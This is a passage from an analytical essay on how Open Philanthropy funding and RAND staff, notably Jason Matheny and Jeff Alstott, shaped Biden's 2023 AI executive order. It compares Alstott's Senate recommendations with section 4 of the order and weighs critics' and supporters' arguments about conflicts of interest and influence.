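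A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 weakens part of this reply. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it doesn't show that candidates were tested for their beliefs. But a programme can attract like-minded people without such a test, by advertising its priorities.

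The congressional offices mostly stressed that elected members made the decisions. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's said that his had little to do with AI policy. This is a fair defence against the charge that Horizon controlled legislation. It is less convincing against the worry that fellows influence what senators pay attention to, because a busy office relies on whoever understands the subject to decide which problems the senator hears about. Politico's examples mostly concern this sort of access. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time, although that fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

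RAND's own training programme, which Open Philanthropy's gifts helped to fund, is a less direct route into government. Its fellows do research at RAND rather than work in a senator's office, though they may take government jobs later. Cruz also asked Matheny to identify everyone at RAND who had received pay for RAND work from another organisation since January 2021, which would include fellows whom Horizon paid.

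### Shared research and security standards

Joint research gives a partner some influence over questions and methods, but not over what a company or government does with the answers. In Canary, the biological risk project, RAND contributes expertise in biosecurity and METR contributes expertise in measuring what models can do. The results can change something only if companies take an interest, since only they can delay a model or strengthen its safeguards.

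RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) has had a clearer effect on companies. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for training or keeping its safeguards. Nevo led the study, and Alstott was a co-author. The report describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and sets out five levels of security, from one that can keep out amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

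Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, used RAND's security levels in the 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommends stronger security as its models gain more dangerous abilities. This does not establish that the company's security meets the recommended levels, but it does show that RAND can influence a company through useful technical work, without anyone from RAND sitting on its board.

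### What the donors owned

Jaan Tallinn, who also gives to RAND, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz invested. Both men were therefore funding AI safety research while owning part of a company that such research might help or hinder. Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, by contrast, was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. But Moskovitz had another financial connection to OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, who had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

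Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was directing its AI strategy in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and would put any returns into philanthropy. Moving his shares to his charity in 2025 made that promise much harder to break. It removed most of his personal financial interest, but his charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so if the charity has kept the shares, they are probably worth far more than the $500 million reported in 2025. A grantmaker in that position can have a conflict of interest without being greedy, because believing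 that its grants do a lot of good is enough reason to want the company to do well.

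## Did these ties shape federal AI policy, and how do critics and supporters read them?

RAND staff helped write President Biden's 2023 AI order, and they probably suggested some of its provisions before the White House did. But Ted Cruz exaggerated when he claimed that the order contained everything RAND had recommended to the Senate. Biden left out the most demanding recommendations and weakened most of the others.

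### What RAND did for the White House

The main account is Brendan Bordelon's mid-December 2023 Politico article, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Cruz relied on it in his September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security, including the reporting rules for developers.

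RAND did not deny helping with Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday as saying, in RAND's defence, that it exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

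An AI researcher whom Politico did not name was harsher, calling RAND's role an "influence operation" because it was the "initial recommender for key provisions". In the quotation, which the right-leaning site Liberty Nation repeated, the researcher said that helping the White House carry out its own priorities would have been technical assistance. The distinction is useful, but I would expect a policy research organisation to propose ideas as well as help its client carry out existing ones.

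RAND gave a narrower account in a September 2025 statement for Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*. It said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This can be consistent with the earlier statements, since officials can ask for recommendations and Matheny can leave the drafting to his staff. But if Politico was right about the drafts, "analysis" understates what RAND provided. Matheny may also have had indirect influence, because Alstott told senators that his own proposals built on Matheny's earlier testimony.

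### How much of Alstott's advice Biden took

Alstott made six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six", but its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not support his claim.

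| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for huge computations | Required owners to report clusters; planned identity checks and reports for foreign customers only |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to report their security measures |
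| Require independent safety assessments before training, during it and before release | Required developers to report the results of safety tests, without independent approval |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | Planned a screening framework that included customer checks, and told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow it |
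| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same framework, but set no length |

The closest match is the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which Alstott said was several times more than any existing system had needed. The cluster thresholds differ. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips, while Biden chose a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then common in training, so reaching Biden's threshold would have taken around 100,000 of them, ten times Alstott's figure. The gap shrinks at lower precision, where the chip is faster.

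The biggest difference concerns independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and said a failed assessment could delay a model's release until its safety and security problems were fixed. Under section 4, by contrast, a company that found a dangerous ability had to tell the government but could still release the model. Cruz's claim would have been nearly accurate if he had said that RAND and the White House were interested in the same subjects.

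### Where the ideas came from

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that RAND thought of a provision first. If RAND was already helping the White House by mid-September, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew officials were considering. RAND and the White House could also both have taken the measures from somewhere else.

There is evidence that two of the provisions had older sources. The checks on foreign cloud customers extended an order Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Gene synthesis screening was also an established idea, and Biden told officials to draw on existing government guidance. But part of that history involves RAND's president. In a talk he gave as IARPA's director, Matheny (2017) described Fun GCAT, an IARPA programme with a budget of more than $50 million that was developing ways to recognise dangerous sequences before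 a machine made them.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but his administration later moved some way towards it. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies. Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's 2023 order. The new order expanded voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but did not introduce licensing.

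Trump's officials had no obvious wish to copy a policy they had attacked. Most likely, governments worried about the same models tend to adopt the same measures. RAND may have influenced Trump's officials too, but that influence would be harder to attribute to its connections in the Biden White House.

Dated drafts would show who proposed what much better than comparisons like these. Cruz gave Matheny until 27 September 2024 to explain RAND's role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). RAND does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Cruz could not have forced it to answer because his party was in the minority.

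### Donors and the neglect of present harms

The complaint that donors drew attention away from existing harms comes mostly from the left and from academics who study bias and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji made this complaint about the Horizon fellowships. DailyAI described a similar criticism of RAND, that its ties to effective altruism might skew its research away from problems such as racial bias and copyright infringement. Some on the right have borrowed the argument, and Liberty Nation also mentioned racial bias.

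Biden's order partly supports this. Its eight guiding principles included civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, so the White House had not dropped those subjects. But section 4, where RAND reportedly did most of its work, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on dangerous models. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, produced testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had done on a short list of dangers. The list included help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but not bias.

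RAND told Fox News that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. Fox's examples support this better than they support its description of Matheny as a "doomsayer". One was a RAND warning that people were using chatbots as "pseudo-therapists" on an unprecedented scale, a concern about products already on sale.

The stronger version of the complaint is that donors can increase the amount of research on catastrophic risks without changing any conclusions, because they probably pay for a large part of RAND's AI centre. Whether that is a distortion depends on how likely one thinks those catastrophes are, and on whether anyone else would have paid for the work.

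### Whether the rules favoured large companies

Cruz, from the right, argued that the order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". He thought RAND's connections to Anthropic and OpenAI explained its interest in such rules. Fox News wrote that many in the industry saw the order as government overreach, but named none of them. DailyAI raised the concern that rules Google and OpenAI support could hurt open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use.

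Cruz got one link wrong when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a reason for concern, but it doesn't make Open Philanthropy part of the company.

The main reporting threshold also makes the charge look weak. An H100 running at 40% of the speed given above would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much on one model can afford to write reports. Most start-ups would never have come near the threshold, so the burden fell on the companies that the rule was supposed to protect.

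The charge is more plausible for biological models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden set the threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. On the same assumptions, reaching it would cost about $140,000, which many small companies and university laboratories could afford. Alstott had not recommended this lower threshold in his testimony.

Alstott's independent assessments would have been a much bigger obstacle for newcomers, because delays and repeated tests hurt a company with little cash more than they hurt Google. He told senators that oversight would strengthen American competitiveness by making products safer and more reliable. That may be true for the country as a whole, but it doesn't address the concern about small companies.

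### Matheny's talk and the charge of placing allies

The accusation that Matheny planted like-minded people in government also comes mainly from the right. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview". In this account, Matheny set out his plan at a 2017 effective altruism conference and then carried it out, helping his allies to "infiltrate" think tanks, government and contractors.

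Readers looking for evidence of a plan can point to the talk, in which Matheny told effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" that they should be picking, and that the movement was nowhere near the saturation point. To explain the appeal, he calculated that someone with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences $1 billion in expectation. He recommended contracting and think tanks as other ways to influence policy, and invited anyone interested in national security or catastrophic risks to contact him.

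Much of the rest was ordinary career advice. Matheny suggested stints of two to five years, reading officials' biographies on Wikipedia, and moving between government, industry and academia to spread good practice. He covered vaccines, foreign aid and animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks. AI came up several times, but he didn't call for regulating it. His first example of an influential think tank was the conservative Heritage Foundation. He never used the word "infiltrate", and he spoke openly while serving as an agency director.

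Fox quoted him as saying that junior positions can "wield incredible influence". According to the transcript, he said they "can have incredible influence", and he was talking about White House budget staff.

I think both readings are partly right. Matheny did want more effective altruists in government so that they would affect decisions. He then did much of what he had described by founding a think tank that trained people for policy jobs and bringing a colleague from it into the White House. But political and religious movements often encourage their members to enter public service. To show something improper, critics would need evidence that Matheny passed over better candidates or hid who was paying, and Fox's source gave no example of either.

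RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. In a 2023 interview with ChinaTalk, Matheny said that for some roles focused on long-term issues, RAND's interviewers ask how candidates think about compassion towards future generations. This complicates RAND's reply a little, because an effective altruist is likely to have an answer ready, although anyone might give a good one. He also said that RAND's technology and security fellows could choose how to spend about 80% of their time, which suggests that RAND did not closely direct them once they arrived.

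Cruz also asked four federal agencies in 2024 about staff on loan from outside organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) pointed out that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. This seems a fair complaint whatever one thinks of Matheny, because without a central record nobody can easily tell whether one network supplies an unusual share of these staff.

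### The warning to NIST

In the same month as Politico's report, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. They worried that it would fund outside groups whose research wasn't good enough. Findings in the field were "often self-referential", they wrote, and hadn't been improved by answering expert criticism. They asked NIST for a briefing on how it would award grants, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

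Nextgov didn't mention RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) did, presenting the letter as a concern about how research from groups like RAND might affect NIST's work. It is unclear whether NIST gave RAND a grant. If it did, there would be a specific conflict to examine, because RAND would have helped write section 4, which gave NIST much of its work on AI testing, and then taken money to help carry out that work.

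This criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan than Cruz's. Independent experts can check whether a study's methods are sound, which also makes the criticism easier to answer.

### What supporters say

The best argument for RAND's involvement is that the government needed the help. Matheny told senators in March 2023 that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). A White House that refused RAND's advice would therefore have relied more on the AI companies, which had far more money at stake. But the government could also have asked a wider range of outsiders. Alstott and the head of CSET were two of the three witnesses at Alstott's hearing (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023), and both came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

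RAND also points to its safeguards, which include reviewing research before publication, screening projects for conflicts of interest and disclosing who paid. Matheny told ChinaTalk that sponsors "own the question" while RAND owns the results, and that RAND persuades them to ask a better question perhaps a third of the time. But Matheny has much more control over the questions RAND studies with Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts.

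More importantly, RAND's usual review process offers little reassurance about the advice that mattered most here, the testimony and the drafts for the White House. Alstott noted that his testimony was not a research publication and that the opinions in it were his own, and the drafts were not publications either.

Open Philanthropy's confidence rested on Matheny's record. When Open Philanthropy (2024) announced another $2.5 million, it again praised that record and said RAND was well placed to use the money. Politico's reports had evidently not deterred the donor. The additional funding suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it doesn't show that RAND was independent.

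RAND's willingness to work for Trump's administration is better evidence against the claim that it serves one political side. Its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its research dealt with Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres, energy, AI evaluations and biosecurity. Several of these topics are also priorities for the donors, so the work doesn't show that RAND would go against the donors' wishes.

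### Attacks on the wider movement in 2026

By 2026 the argument had grown well beyond RAND. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) described attacks by Trump's administration on the effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the attacks told Forlini that the attacks distracted from the public's growing concern about AI. In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION*, a piece for the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, that effective altruists were behind a premeditated campaign to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. The alleged network included political action committees, charities and research nonprofits.

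Three weeks later, Williams (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Both complaints could be partly true, since some effective altruists work at Anthropic while others campaign to slow it down, so the label "effective altruist" is a poor guide to what someone at RAND will recommend. Alstott's proposal for independent assessments would have pleased many people who want a slowdown, and it is the one Biden most clearly declined to adopt.
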